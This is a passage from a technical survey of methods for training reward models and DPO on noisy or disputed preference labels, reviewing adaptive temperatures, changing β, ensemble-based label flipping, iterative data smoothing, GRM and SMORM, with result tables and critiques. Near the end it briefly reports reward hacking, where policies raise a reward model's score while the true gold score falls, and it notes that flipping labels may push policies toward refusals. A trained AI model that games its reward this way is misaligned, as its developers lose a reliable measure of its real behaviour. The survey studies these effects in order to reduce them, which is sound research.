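The solved temperature τ depends on the size of the gap but not its sign, so a pair gets the same τ whether its label strongly contradicts the scores or strongly agrees with them. The balance between wrong and correct labels improves mainly because the correct ones still contribute gradient at large gaps. A memorised wrong label does too, and at a gap of 4 its gradient is 15 times what it would be under the plain loss.

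The method is meant to give ambiguous pairs smaller gaps and clear pairs larger ones. Hong and colleagues prove that, when the share of votes is known, the best τ is at its lower limit if the votes are nearly even and at its upper limit if they are lopsided. With the settings above, the best τ switches from the lower limit to the upper at 72% agreement. The gap is then 0.08 for a pair with 70% agreement and 4.39 for a pair with 75%. Under the plain loss, the gaps are 0.85 and 1.10.

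This sharp switch could cause problems when labels are noisy. If 80% of people prefer A, the best gap is 5.55. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 68%, and the best gap falls to 0.08. The change would be less abrupt in practice because similar pairs share a network. Hong and colleagues also tried a quadratic penalty on τ, which removes the switch. At ρ₀ = 0.1, it gives a gap of 0.35 for 70% agreement and 0.72 for 75%.

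In their main experiments, Hong and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO, using a reward model learned from preference pairs. The table gives the total true reward, averaged over ten runs. They selected the settings by either this reward or the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Task | Plain, selected by reward | Adaptive, selected by reward | Plain, selected by accuracy | Adaptive, selected by accuracy |
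|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

When Hong and colleagues selected by reward, the two losses differed in accuracy by less than a point on every task. The better policies therefore probably came from the sizes of the reward gaps rather than from ranking more pairs correctly. But the adaptive loss has extra settings, and they searched six times as many combinations for it, which favours it when they report the best result. The true reward also supplied every label, so none of the training labels were wrong.

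Hong and colleagues also tested the method in DPO with Llama-2-7B. On dialogue, the quadratic version beat the starting model in 56.0% of comparisons, while plain DPO beat it in 53.4%. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. On summaries, the average τ rose with the annotators' confidence ratings, which supports the idea that the model's gaps track preference strength. Here too, they added no wrong labels.

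### DPO with a changing β

In DPO, β acts as an inverse temperature, multiplying the log-ratio gap to give the implicit reward gap. It also controls how far the policy moves from its starting model, so it has an effect even when all pairs share the same β. Several methods vary β during training, but they differ in which pairs they give a high β.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, raise β as the implicit reward gap grows. Their rule for a single pair is

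β_i = β₀[1 + α(M_i − M₀)],

where M_i is the pair's implicit reward gap, M₀ is a running average and α is a constant. Disputed pairs get a low β, and so a high temperature. The printed rule has no lower limit, however. At α = 0.5, a gap more than 2 below the average makes β negative, which reverses the label.

Wu and colleagues found that setting β separately for each pair worked badly. They mixed HH-RLHF pairs with easier ones, whose rejected responses came from a small language model. When 40% of the pairs were of the easier kind, plain DPO won 29.2% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses. A separate β for each pair lowered this to 16.8%, while one β for each batch raised it to 34.9%. They chose the batch version and added a filter that tends to drop pairs with unusual gaps, some of which may be labelling errors. A batch-wide β applies equally to good and bad labels in the batch,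 so only the filter acts on individual pairs.

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a slightly higher or lower β would separate the two responses better, and adjust β for that pair accordingly. In practice this tends to raise β for pairs with small gaps, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' rule. With Llama-3-8B, the method had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for plain DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. Stronger updates on pairs with small gaps are risky if many of those pairs have wrong labels, and the main experiments don't test that case.

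He et al. fix each pair's β before training. Three language models rate how different the responses are and how confident they are that the recorded preference is right. The product of the two ratings sets β between 0.03 for doubtful pairs and 0.3 for clear ones. At a log-ratio gap of −10, the update is stronger for the clear pair (0.286, against 0.017 for the doubtful pair), as intended. At a gap of 20, it is stronger for the doubtful pair (0.011, against 0.0007 for the clear pair). Long training would therefore push the doubtful pair's responses further apart than the clear pair's.

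They trained on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Plain DPO, best of three β | Random β | Rated β, all raters | Rated β, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57% | – | – | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

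The ratings carry useful information, since they beat random values of β in all three available comparisons. But the combined ratings never beat a well-chosen shared β. The best version did on two models, but He and colleagues picked that version by its score on the same benchmark.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) learn a temperature for each prompt and combine it with a margin based on preference strength. They train five policies, each with a fifth of the prompts held out, and record each policy's gaps on its held-out prompts. They then train a small network to predict a temperature between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt. If a held-out gap is smaller than its margin, a higher temperature lowers the loss, so prompts with surprising labels tend to get higher temperatures.

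A label can be surprising because it is wrong, because the task is hard or because the policy is poor. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that variation in response length alone can change the learned temperatures, so their best version divides each response's log ratio by its length. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this version won 65.3% of comparisons with plain DPO on 800 prompts. It won 56.6% when they fixed every temperature at 1. Each figure comes from one training run.

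In the same experiments, the model trained with β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons with the plain DPO model, and its responses were more than twice as long. Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the baselines, but the result suggests that β-DPO is sensitive to its settings. They trained on the original human labels, without added flips.

### A mean and a variance for each response

The Gaussian reward model derives a pair's temperature from its two responses. It gives response i a mean reward r_i and a standard deviation s_i, and predicts

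P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to σ. The square root acts as a learned temperature.

If the label contradicts a mean gap of 4, raising the square root from 1 to 4 lowers the loss from 10.4 to 1.8 and the update strength from 4.23 to 0.38. Larger variances can therefore reduce the effect of some wrong labels. When the variances stay small, the normal curve is more vulnerable to wrong labels than the logistic curve, because the normal curve's update strength has no upper limit. Each variance also belongs to a response rather than a label, so raising it to reduce the effect of one wrong label also reduces the effect of correct comparisons involving the same response.

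Pairwise data can't determine the scale of the means and variances. Suppose A has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6, and B has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8. The gap between the means and the square root of the summed variances are both 1, so A wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%. Doubling all four numbers doubles both the gap and the square root, so A still wins 84% of the time. Fang and colleagues prove that the same holds for every pair at once, however many comparisons there are. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise.

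Choices among more than two responses don't determine the reward scale either. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies Gaussian rewards that can be correlated across responses, and proves that best-of-three choices can recover means and covariances that pairwise choices can't. But doubling every reward leaves the best of three unchanged, so the scale still has to be set by convention.

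Fang and colleagues fix the scale with a rough quality label for each response, such as bad, normal or good. The labels correspond to two thresholds, a₁ and a₂, and a response passes threshold k with probability q_k = Φ((r − a_k)/s). Writing z_k for Φ⁻¹(q_k) gives two equations with the solution

s = (a₂ − a₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = a₁ + s z₁.

If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response passes the lower one 97.7% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0. Its mean is therefore 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Doubling the mean and standard deviation would leave the lower rate at 97.7% but raise the upper rate to 84%. The method needs two thresholds because the lower rate alone would not show this change.

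Training adds a loss for the quality labels to the soft-label preference loss. The solution above assumes that the preferences and the quality labels reflect the same random variation in how people value a response. In the experiments, however, the quality labels come from splitting the scores of another reward model or an AI judge at two thresholds. Each response has one such score, so its label doesn't vary from person to person. The learned variance may then partly measure how hard that score is to predict, instead of how much people disagree.

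## Using reward models to judge each label

Developers can also train one or more reward models on the recorded labels, use their scores to estimate which labels are wrong, and train a new model on the corrected data. This needs no extra annotation, but the models used to check the labels were trained on those same labels.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested several corrections of this kind in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the conference version of their earlier report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*.

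### Preference strength from ten models

They trained ten reward models from Llama-2-7B on the same preference pairs, each in a different random order. To estimate the preference strength of each pair, they averaged the ten models' reward gaps (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's). If this average, μ, is negative, the ensemble scores the rejected response higher.

About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs have a negative μ, even though all ten models were trained on those labels. The share is about 15% for OpenAI's summary comparisons. One of the negative HH-RLHF pairs is the mislabelled pair with the question about studying for a test, which has μ = −5.86.

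The ten models' estimates vary most for pairs with very large positive or negative gaps, but mainly in the size of the gap rather than its sign. For the test pair, the standard deviation across the models is 0.75, far too small to put the sign in doubt. The corrections use only the mean gap.

Even perfect scores can disagree with labels that haven't been flipped, as they did in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, so the 25% isn't an estimate of the flip rate.

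To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the held-out tenth of HH-RLHF, about 17,000 pairs. They sorted these pairs by μ, divided them into groups of 500 and counted how often the original label matched GPT-4's.

| Group of 500 pairs | Original labels matching GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Highest μ | 95.6% |
| μ closest to zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest μ | 16.4% |

The groups' average gaps run from roughly −2 to 4, where σ(μ) is 0.12 and 0.98. So σ(μ) predicts fairly well how often GPT-4 agrees with the label. Reversing the labels in the bottom group would raise agreement from 16% to 84%, but that group is only 3% of the held-out pairs.

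The ensemble had not trained on these pairs, so memorised labels can't explain the pattern, but a shared bias could explain part of it. If the ensemble and GPT-4 both overrate long answers, they will tend to reject the same labels, including correct ones. Having people relabel the bottom group would be a better test. In this project, people agreed with GPT-4 91% of the time and with each other 93% of the time, but the paper uses those figures to support GPT-4's general reliability and doesn't separate out the pairs that the ensemble rejects.

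### Training on each tenth of the data

Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by μ and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. They measured accuracy on the original held-out labels. Models trained on the bottom two tenths scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Those trained on the next two scored about 50%, and the remaining six tenths gave useful models. The top tenth did not produce the best model, because that model overfitted its easy pairs.

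When they reversed the labels in the bottom two tenths, models trained on those pairs performed about as well as models trained on ordinary data. In another series of runs, they started with the weakest pairs and gradually added stronger ones. The model needed a large amount of good data to make up for the weak early data.

Wang and colleagues class the bottom 20% of pairs as incorrect and the next 20% as ambiguous, but the same results would appear in data with no mistakes. Suppose 70% of people prefer one style of answer, 30% prefer another, and every label is honest. The pairs at the bottom of the ranking would be those labelled by the minority. A model trained only on them would learn the minority's taste and predict most held-out labels wrongly, and reversing the labels would fix this. The experiment is good evidence that the ensemble's preferences carry over to new pairs, but it doesn't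 show whether the labels the ensemble rejects are errors.

### Flipping and smoothing suspect labels

The simplest correction is to flip the labels of the pairs with the lowest μ. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 5% in the summary data. Both figures are well below the shares of pairs with a negative μ, so most of the labels that the ensemble contradicts stayed the same.

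A milder correction gives suspect pairs a soft label. The experiments used values of 0.05 and 0.2 for the bottom tenth of pairs and 0.8 for the top tenth. These values make sense only as target probabilities for the recorded winner. The printed smoothing formula subtracts the value from 1, which would give the recorded winner a target of 0.2 in the top tenth, the clearest pairs in the dataset. Targets of 0.05 and 0.2 almost reverse the suspect labels, since the loss is lowest when the recorded winner's reward is 2.94 or 1.39 below the loser's, respectively.

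With the rest of the data unchanged, flipping the labels or using either soft label made accuracy rise faster and kept it from falling later. Soft labels helped less on other pairs, and a target of 0.7 had almost no effect on ambiguous ones. On the top tenth, a target of 0.8 kept the training loss from falling to zero, but accuracy still declined late in training.

Wang and colleagues also tried standard methods for noisy labels but found them poorly suited to preference data, because these methods usually assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

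### Using the strengths as margins

They also used μ as an adaptive margin. The printed loss is

−[log σ(Δ) − μ],

with the margin outside the logarithm. Since μ is a fixed number for each pair, it vanishes on differentiation, and training would be the same as with the plain loss. But the reported learning curves differ from the plain ones, and the text describes larger margins as forcing larger gaps. The implementation therefore probably uses the usual margin loss, −log σ(Δ − μ). The group's code repository, *MOSS RLHF* (2023), offers reward-model training code and a copy of HH-RLHF annotated with preference strengths, so other researchers can test both versions without training ten models first.

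Let r be the new model's score for a response and r̄ the ensemble's average score. Since μ is the gap in r̄, Δ − μ is the gap in r − r̄, so the loss with the margin inside is the plain loss applied to r − r̄. If r̄ already minimises the plain loss on the data, this loss is lowest when r − r̄ = r̄, or r = 2r̄. The new model would then rank the responses exactly as r̄ does, with gaps twice as large, and wrong labels would influence the final order just as much.

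The margin does help early in training, when all gaps are near zero. The table gives the update strengths at that point for three pairs from HH-RLHF and includes the combined method, described below.

| Pair | μ | Plain loss | Margin | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying for a test (mislabelled) | −5.86 | 0.5 | 0.003 | −0.497 |
| Running routine (ambiguous) | 0.0027 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
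| Singer's address (clear) | 9.16 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

At first, the margin reduces the mislabelled pair's update to almost zero and doubles the clear pair's. This protection is gone by the time each gap has reached μ. All three pairs then have an update strength of 0.5, so the mislabelled pair's update is as strong as the clear pair's but pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues found that the margin improved accuracy on every kind of pair they tried, but only slightly on the strongest pairs and the ambiguous ones. They also tested flipping the labels on the bottom pairs before adding the margin.

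### Copying the ensemble

The combined method, which Wang and colleagues call label smoothing using adaptive margin, sets each pair's soft label to σ(μ). Its loss is

−σ(μ) log σ(Δ) − σ(−μ) log σ(−Δ),

and its update strength is σ(μ) − σ(Δ), which is zero when Δ = μ. The new model's target is thus the ensemble's own average gap.

The recorded labels now affect the new model only through what the ensemble learned from them, so this is knowledge distillation from ten reward models into one. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected responses of a pair after the ensemble had scored them, both μ and Δ would change sign and the loss would stay the same.

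The student can still be better than any one of its teachers, because averaging removes some of the variation from training order, though not the errors that all ten models share. The experiments compare the student only with a single model trained on the plain loss, although using the ensemble's average score directly as the reward would also be a natural comparison.

Wang and colleagues found this method particularly effective among those they tried on the top tenth of the data. At μ = 4 the target is 0.982, so the method smooths a clear pair far less than a fixed target of 0.8 would, and it preserves the difference between a clear preference and an even clearer one.

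### Accuracy on original and cleaned labels

To see which models were fitting noise, Wang and colleagues trained them for two to three passes over HH-RLHF and measured their accuracy on three versions of the held-out data: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two sets of labels agreed.

With the plain loss, accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell markedly on all three versions. With the margin alone, accuracy followed a similar path but fell less. Accuracy remained stable with flipping, with flipping plus the margin, and with the combined method. On the summary data, accuracy under the plain loss also declined late in training.

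One pass over the 153,000 training pairs takes about 4,800 steps at a batch size of 32, so almost all of the decline happens in the second pass. A developer who stops after one pass would avoid most of it without correcting any labels.

At its peak, the plain model was more accurate than the models trained with flipping or the combined method on the original labels, but not on the cleaned ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to fitting noise, but random errors can't explain it because they can't be predicted on new pairs. The plain model must have learned a pattern in people's choices that GPT-4 doesn't share. That pattern could be a common error or a real preference. If it is a real preference, the corrected models are worse at the task the labels were collected for.

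The differences are small either way. On the original labels, the accuracies plotted for all the methods lie roughly between 66% and 71%.

### Policies trained with the corrected models

Wang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, always using the reward model from the end of the first pass. Any improvement therefore had to come from differences already present after one pass, not from the greater stability in later passes.

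GPT-4-turbo compared the policies with one trained on the plain reward model, using 100 prompts for each of four tasks. The harmlessness prompts came from attempts to provoke bad behaviour. One summary task used Reddit posts, as in training, and the other used news articles. The table gives wins, ties and losses.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
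| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 | 49 / 15 / 36 |
| Flipping | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 53 / 12 / 35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 | 52 / 14 / 34 |
| Combined method | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

The results were clearest on harmlessness, where all three methods that correct suspect labels won about 60 to 70 comparisons and lost at most 10, while using the margin alone mostly led to ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels on harmful prompts may be especially noisy.

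Chance could easily explain any method's lead on helpfulness. Even flipping with the margin had 28 wins against 16 losses, and two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Wang and colleagues mention a possible conflict between learning to be helpful and learning to be harmless.

The methods rank in the opposite order on summaries. On Reddit posts, the margin won 65 comparisons and lost 25, while flipping labels alone won 53 and lost 42, a difference that could be due to chance. The summary data have fewer suspect labels, so correcting them should matter less. On news articles, only the combined method has a clear lead.

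The harmlessness gap between the methods is smaller when each policy is compared with the model before PPO. The margin policy won 69 and lost 15 of these comparisons, and the combined policy won 79 and lost 3. Both policies improved a good deal on that model, so the margin policy's 22 wins against ordinary RLHF understate how much it improved through training with its reward model.

GPT-4-turbo also judged harmlessness and helpfulness under the same instructions, which were to favour replies that were both. In the paper's example, a homeless user wants to live in a Walmart. The ordinary RLHF policy responds with an apology and a refusal to answer. The policy trained with the combined method advises against staying there without permission and suggests organisations that provide shelter. Some of the wins on "harmlessness" may therefore come from making refusals more useful rather than from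 giving fewer harmful answers.

On two general benchmarks the gains were modest:

| Reward model | MT-Bench score | Arena-Hard win rate | Average length on Arena-Hard (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.82 | 50.0% | 338 |
| Margin | 6.11 | 53.8% | 356 |
| Flipping | 6.22 | 55.2% | 364 |
| Flipping and margin | 6.27 | 52.0% | 366 |
| Combined method | 6.32 | 55.3% | 386 |

The policies trained with the four corrected reward models all scored higher than the plain policy, but they also wrote longer responses. The combined policy scored highest, and its responses were 14% longer than the plain policy's. Automated judges often favour longer answers, so length may account for part of the gain.

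### Stability during PPO

Wang and colleagues ran PPO without the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes any instability easier to see. On dialogue, training was more stable when the reward model suppressed incorrect and ambiguous preferences. The KL divergence rose steadily, and perplexity, which is higher when the policy assigns lower probability to its own text, did not jump. On summaries, the measures fluctuated little under any method.

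The dialogue result is suggestive, but perplexity stayed between about 1.01 and 1.02 for every method, so even the less stable runs were far from collapse. The methods also produce scores on different scales. The margin widens the gaps between scores, while the combined method keeps them at the ensemble's level. Without a KL penalty, a change of scale affects PPO in ways that have little to do with wrong labels.

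### Circular judgements

Since the ensemble learned from the labels it judges, it can miss a wrong label in two ways. The first is memorisation. If the ten models had trained until they fitted every pair, μ would be positive for every pair and no label would look suspect. Short training limits this, and a developer can avoid it by splitting the data and scoring each part with models trained on the other parts, as Khorasani and colleagues did to learn temperatures for DPO. The check against GPT-4 used held-out pairs, but the flipping was applied to pairs the ensemble had trained on, so the 84% success rate for the bottom group is only a rough guide to how many flips were correct.

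Scoring held-out pairs doesn't help with errors that recur across the data. If most annotators reward answers with dead links, all ten models will learn to do so. A careful annotator who prefers the answer without the link will then produce a label with a negative μ. Flipping it removes one of the few correct labels on that question and strengthens the next reward model's bias.

An ensemble trained on these labels also cannot distinguish minority preferences from labelling mistakes. Suppose 30% of the labels on a certain kind of pair favour B. This could be because 30% of people prefer B, or because everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are mistakes. In both cases, training with the plain loss leads to a gap of 0.85 in favour of A, so every label for B has μ = −0.85.

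| Treatment of labels for B | Resulting share for A | If 30% prefer B | If 30% of labels are slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 70% | Correct | Too low |
| Flip them | 100% | Too high | Correct |
| Combined method | 70% | Correct | Too low |

Flipping assumes that every label it changes is a mistake. The combined method doesn't, and in this idealised case it reproduces the shares in the data, so it corrects nothing on average. It helps by removing the variation between individual labels, which prevents the network from memorising them. It is safer than flipping when developers don't know why annotators disagree, but it can't repair gaps that real mistakes have shrunk.

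Such confusion is likely in HH-RLHF because its helpfulness and harmlessness labels follow different standards. On a borderline request, an ensemble that has learned to favour cautious responses from the harmlessness data can classify a correct helpfulness label as wrong. Flipping that label would favour refusals, which is consistent with the large gains on harmlessness and little change in helpfulness. Counting the flipped pairs from each task would test this explanation.

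The judgements also get worse as noise increases, which is when developers need them most. Qu and colleagues had the same problem with their learned weights for DPO.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

A single reward model can also revise its labels as it trains. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) addresses a problem that can arise even when annotators are careful. Suppose three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the plain loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so with enough training the model scores it above the first. A policy that maximises the score will then choose the wrong response.

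Stopping early prevents this. If all scores start equal, one training step over the full data changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus losses. The first response typically has about 460 more wins than losses, and the third has one more win than losses. Zhu and colleagues suggest this explains why developers get good results from a single pass, though the scores may still be far from their true values.

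Their method allows longer training by fading the labels. After each pass, it replaces the target y for the recorded winner with

(1−β)y + βσ(Δ),

where β sets how far the target moves toward the model's current prediction. The experiments with language models use β = 0.7. A hard label then changes as follows after the first pass:

| Reward gap Δ | New target | Best gap in the next pass |
|---|---|---|
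| −4 | 0.31 | −0.79 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 4.36 |

When the target changes, every pair's update strength falls to 30% of its previous value, so the balance between disputed and agreed pairs stays the same. The benefit comes later in training. The plain loss can keep raising the disputed pair's gap from −4 past zero without limit, whereas the new target stops raising it at −0.79, so the response that the model scored higher keeps its lead. The new target in effect reverses a label when the model gives the recorded winner less than a 29% probability.

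The direct weight of the recorded labels in the targets falls to 30% after one revision, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. From then on, the model trains almost entirely on its own earlier predictions.

### What the fading labels converge to

Zhu and colleagues prove that the process can come to rest only when all responses have the same score. Their proof uses one confidence, y, for all the labels on a pair. If 90% of labels favour A and y is 0.9, the average target for A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Each revision adds the same noise again, so the target drifts toward 0.5.

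The printed algorithm is different because each comparison has its own target. Whether the label was A or B, the target moves toward the model's current prediction for the pair. Once it gets there, the gradient is zero, so the scores and targets stop changing and the scores don't collapse. This is circular, because any set of scores would match its own targets once the influence of the original labels had faded.

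The method depends on what the model learns before the labels fade. Zhu and colleagues show that, under the right settings, the scores of frequently compared responses get close to their true values while their labels are still almost intact. The scores of rarely compared responses barely move before their labels fade, so a single unlucky comparison does little harm. The proof requires β times the length of training to be small. The language-model experiments use a β of 0.7 per pass, which is too large for the guarantee to apply.

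The analysis also shows that the method can resist an isolated error on an unusual pair, because its influence fades before the network has learned it. But when many annotators share an error, it appears throughout the data, and the network learns it in the first pass along with everything else.

A second version keeps the hard labels and weights each pair by 2c − 1, where c is a running estimate of the model's confidence in the label. If c falls below one half, the weight is zero and the pair is dropped. The true scores are one of this version's fixed points, so it is better in theory, but in preliminary experiments it did worse than the first version and still overfitted. Zhu and colleagues conclude that results for unlimited data may be a poor guide when a network has many parameters and few samples.

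### Experiments with fading labels

For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human labels on the HH-RLHF pairs with simulated ones. They treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores, and drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability given by those scores. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

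With the plain loss, the loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two passes, but with fading labels it kept falling until training converged. The larger models improved more after the first pass, possibly because their predictions made better targets. Zhu and colleagues also found that it helped to return to the best saved version of the model at the end of each pass, since one bad set of revised labels can damage later training. This is a form of early stopping, so it is harder to tell how much the fading itself contributes.

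Policies with 125 million parameters were trained with PPO against the version of each reward model that had the lowest validation loss, so the plain loss also benefited from early stopping. Under the plain reward model, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, while under the model trained with fading labels it kept rising. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, the two reward models differed much less in accuracy and loss, but the policies' true rewards still differed substantially.

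These policy results are more direct than those of Wang and colleagues, because the experiment has a known true reward and doesn't rely on GPT-4's judgments. But the only noise was the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already assumes, with no misclicks on obvious pairs and no mistaken beliefs shared among annotators. The experiments therefore test whether the method avoids memorising labels that are wrong by chance, which is the problem it was designed for. They don't show whether a model that learns from its own predictions can recover from errors it has already learned.

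## Comparisons under added noise and in policy training

Zhu and colleagues compared their method mainly with the plain loss. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduce a reward model called SMORM, gives results for a margin, label smoothing and an ensemble on the same data. A developer needs these results to choose between the three.

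SMORM has two output layers on one network. The first outputs the usual score and is trained with the plain loss on preference pairs. The second predicts ratings of single responses for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and is trained with squared error. In the SMORM-F version, policy training uses only the first layer's score. Since the pairwise loss is unmodified, any improvement comes from the extra ratings, which change the shared network.

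### Margins, smoothing and ensembles side by side

The figures for margins, smoothing and ensembles match those in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). They are not new measurements, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about these losses.

Yang and colleagues' own method, GRM, also keeps the plain loss. A new reward model has a randomly initialised scoring layer, and training through it can damage what the language model has already learned. With only 8,000 training pairs, a fully trained reward model scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, while one with a frozen language model scored 68.8%. GRM therefore keeps the text-generating layer and adds a text-generation loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.01 or less.

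The reward models were trained for two passes on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The margin was the difference between the two responses' ratings, the smoothing rate was 0.1, and the ensemble averaged three models. The table shows the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter models on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on two tests whose prompts and responses come from other sources.

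| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400K / 40K | HHH-Alignment, 400K / 40K | MT-Bench, 400K / 40K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 / 69.6 | 75.0 / 69.8 | 72.6 / 71.0 |
| Smoothing | 71.5 / 68.5 | 72.1 / 68.8 | 71.2 / 71.9 |
| Ensemble | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| GRM | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |
| SMORM-F | 76.0 / 72.9 | 83.2 / 77.4 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

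Only the ensemble, GRM and SMORM-F matched or beat the plain loss in every comparison. Adding the margin raised the average score over the three tests by 1.0 points with the larger training set and 0.7 points with the smaller one. Label smoothing lowered the average by 0.6 points with the larger set and raised it by 0.3 points with the smaller one. HHH-Alignment has only about 200 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 3 points.

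On RewardBench, the effects of margins and smoothing change sign from one setting to the next:

| Method | 2B model, 400K | 7B model, 400K | 2B model, 40K | 7B model, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 68.2 | 76.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 |
| Margin | 70.2 | 74.5 | 66.1 | 62.8 |
| Smoothing | 70.6 | 76.3 | 61.1 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble | 71.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| GRM, linear scoring layer | 71.5 | 79.5 | 69.5 | 78.3 |
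| SMORM-F | 72.8 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 77.8 |

Smoothing's largest gain, 3.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs, comes mostly from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 79.7%. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 74.7% to 67.5%. Category scores can change a lot even when the loss stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give different figures for the plain model in this setting, apparently from a new run with a lower learning rate. In their figures, the overall score is almost the same, at 68.5, but the safety score is 64.9%, about ten points lower.

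The smoothing rows may also be unreliable because Yang and colleagues' paper contains the same faulty smoothing formula as Zhang and colleagues'. If the code followed it, the "smoothed" loss was only a rescaled plain loss, and the rows would show little except variation between runs. Gains and losses of several points would fit either that explanation or a real but inconsistent effect of smoothing.

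### Best-of-n and PPO results

To test the reward models on new responses, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to relabel 20,000 pairs and trained the other reward models on those labels. They then used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, with n between 1 and 405. The gold model scored the responses each reward model picked.

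With 7-billion-parameter reward models, GRM's picks reached an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the plain model's. Some baselines stopped improving or got worse beyond about 150 responses. Margins and ensembles helped, but less than GRM did. The most helpful of these was an ensemble that used the lowest of its three scores. In PPO training with GRM, both the gold scores and the reward model's own scores rose, whereas with the baselines the gold scores began to fall early while the reward models' own scores kept rising.

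Yang and colleagues repeated the tests after reversing 25% of the training labels at random. Most policies then deteriorated more, while GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. This is one of the few experiments that measure how flipped labels affect a trained policy. The result favours regularising the network's representations over changing the pairwise loss, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random flips may not resemble real annotation errors.

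Zhang and colleagues' PPO results are only partly consistent with this. When the reward model's training pairs and the policy's prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, the gold score under GRM rose quickly and then fell, and only SMORM's kept rising. In a harder case, they trained the reward models on Skywork's 80,000 pairs but still used Unified-Feedback prompts for the policy. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as n grew. With 7-billion-parameter models, neither GRM nor the plain model showed clear signs of reward hacking.

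GPT-4o preferred the SMORM policy to the plain one on 75.7% of 500 prompts, and to the GRM policy on 69.5%. These runs had no flipped labels, and SMORM had ratings that the other models lacked. The results are therefore evidence for extra supervision, not for any treatment of noise.

Zhang and colleagues also call GRM unstable because its RewardBench score varied between about 45 and 65 as they changed the weight of the text loss from 0.01 to 10. Yang and colleagues had already found a weight of 0.1 too high, so most of that range is outside what they recommend.

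### Discarding labels that clash with similar examples

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, leaves out training examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples. It trains a small network on individually labeled responses instead of preference pairs. The network predicts whether a response is good from a fixed embedding of the prompt and response. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the Bradley-Terry loss.

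For each batch, the method calculates the cost of matching every labelled example i to every prediction j:

C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j).

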